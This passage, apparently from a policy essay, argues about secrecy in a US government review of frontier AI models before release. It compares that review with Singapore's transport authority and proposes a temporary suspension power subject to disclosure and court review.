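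Secrecy gives an advantage to the companies that took part in the discussions, as Stan (2026) argues about large developers in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. A start-up that expects to reach the frontier next year cannot prepare for a review whose terms it has never seen. Conner worries about worse abuses, such as a president who gives one political party early access to a model before an election, or holds back a rival of a company in which he has invested. Conner has no evidence that either has happened, but these possibilities are hard to rule out when the list of trusted partners is secret.

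Singapore's Land Transport Authority (LTA) does not publish its pass mark either, which complicates the criticism. But companies there know the stages they must go through, the law that applies and the authority that decides, and a minister has to answer questions about the process in Parliament. Keeping the required driving distance secret is a flaw, but outsiders can follow the rest of the system. Even if the American benchmark has to stay secret, the government could publish the names of the officials who decide, the deadline for a decision and the means of appeal.

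Discretion lets the government act quickly. Commerce acted three days after Fable's release, and if the jailbreak had been as dangerous as Sacks said, a month of hearings would have been a disaster. A law could preserve that speed with a temporary power to suspend a model, as Conner proposes, subject to disclosure and court review. Anthropic also says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process grounded in technical facts. Under such a law, Commerce could still have sent its letter that Friday evening, but within days it would have had to show a judge what Fable could do that Haiku 4.5 could not.
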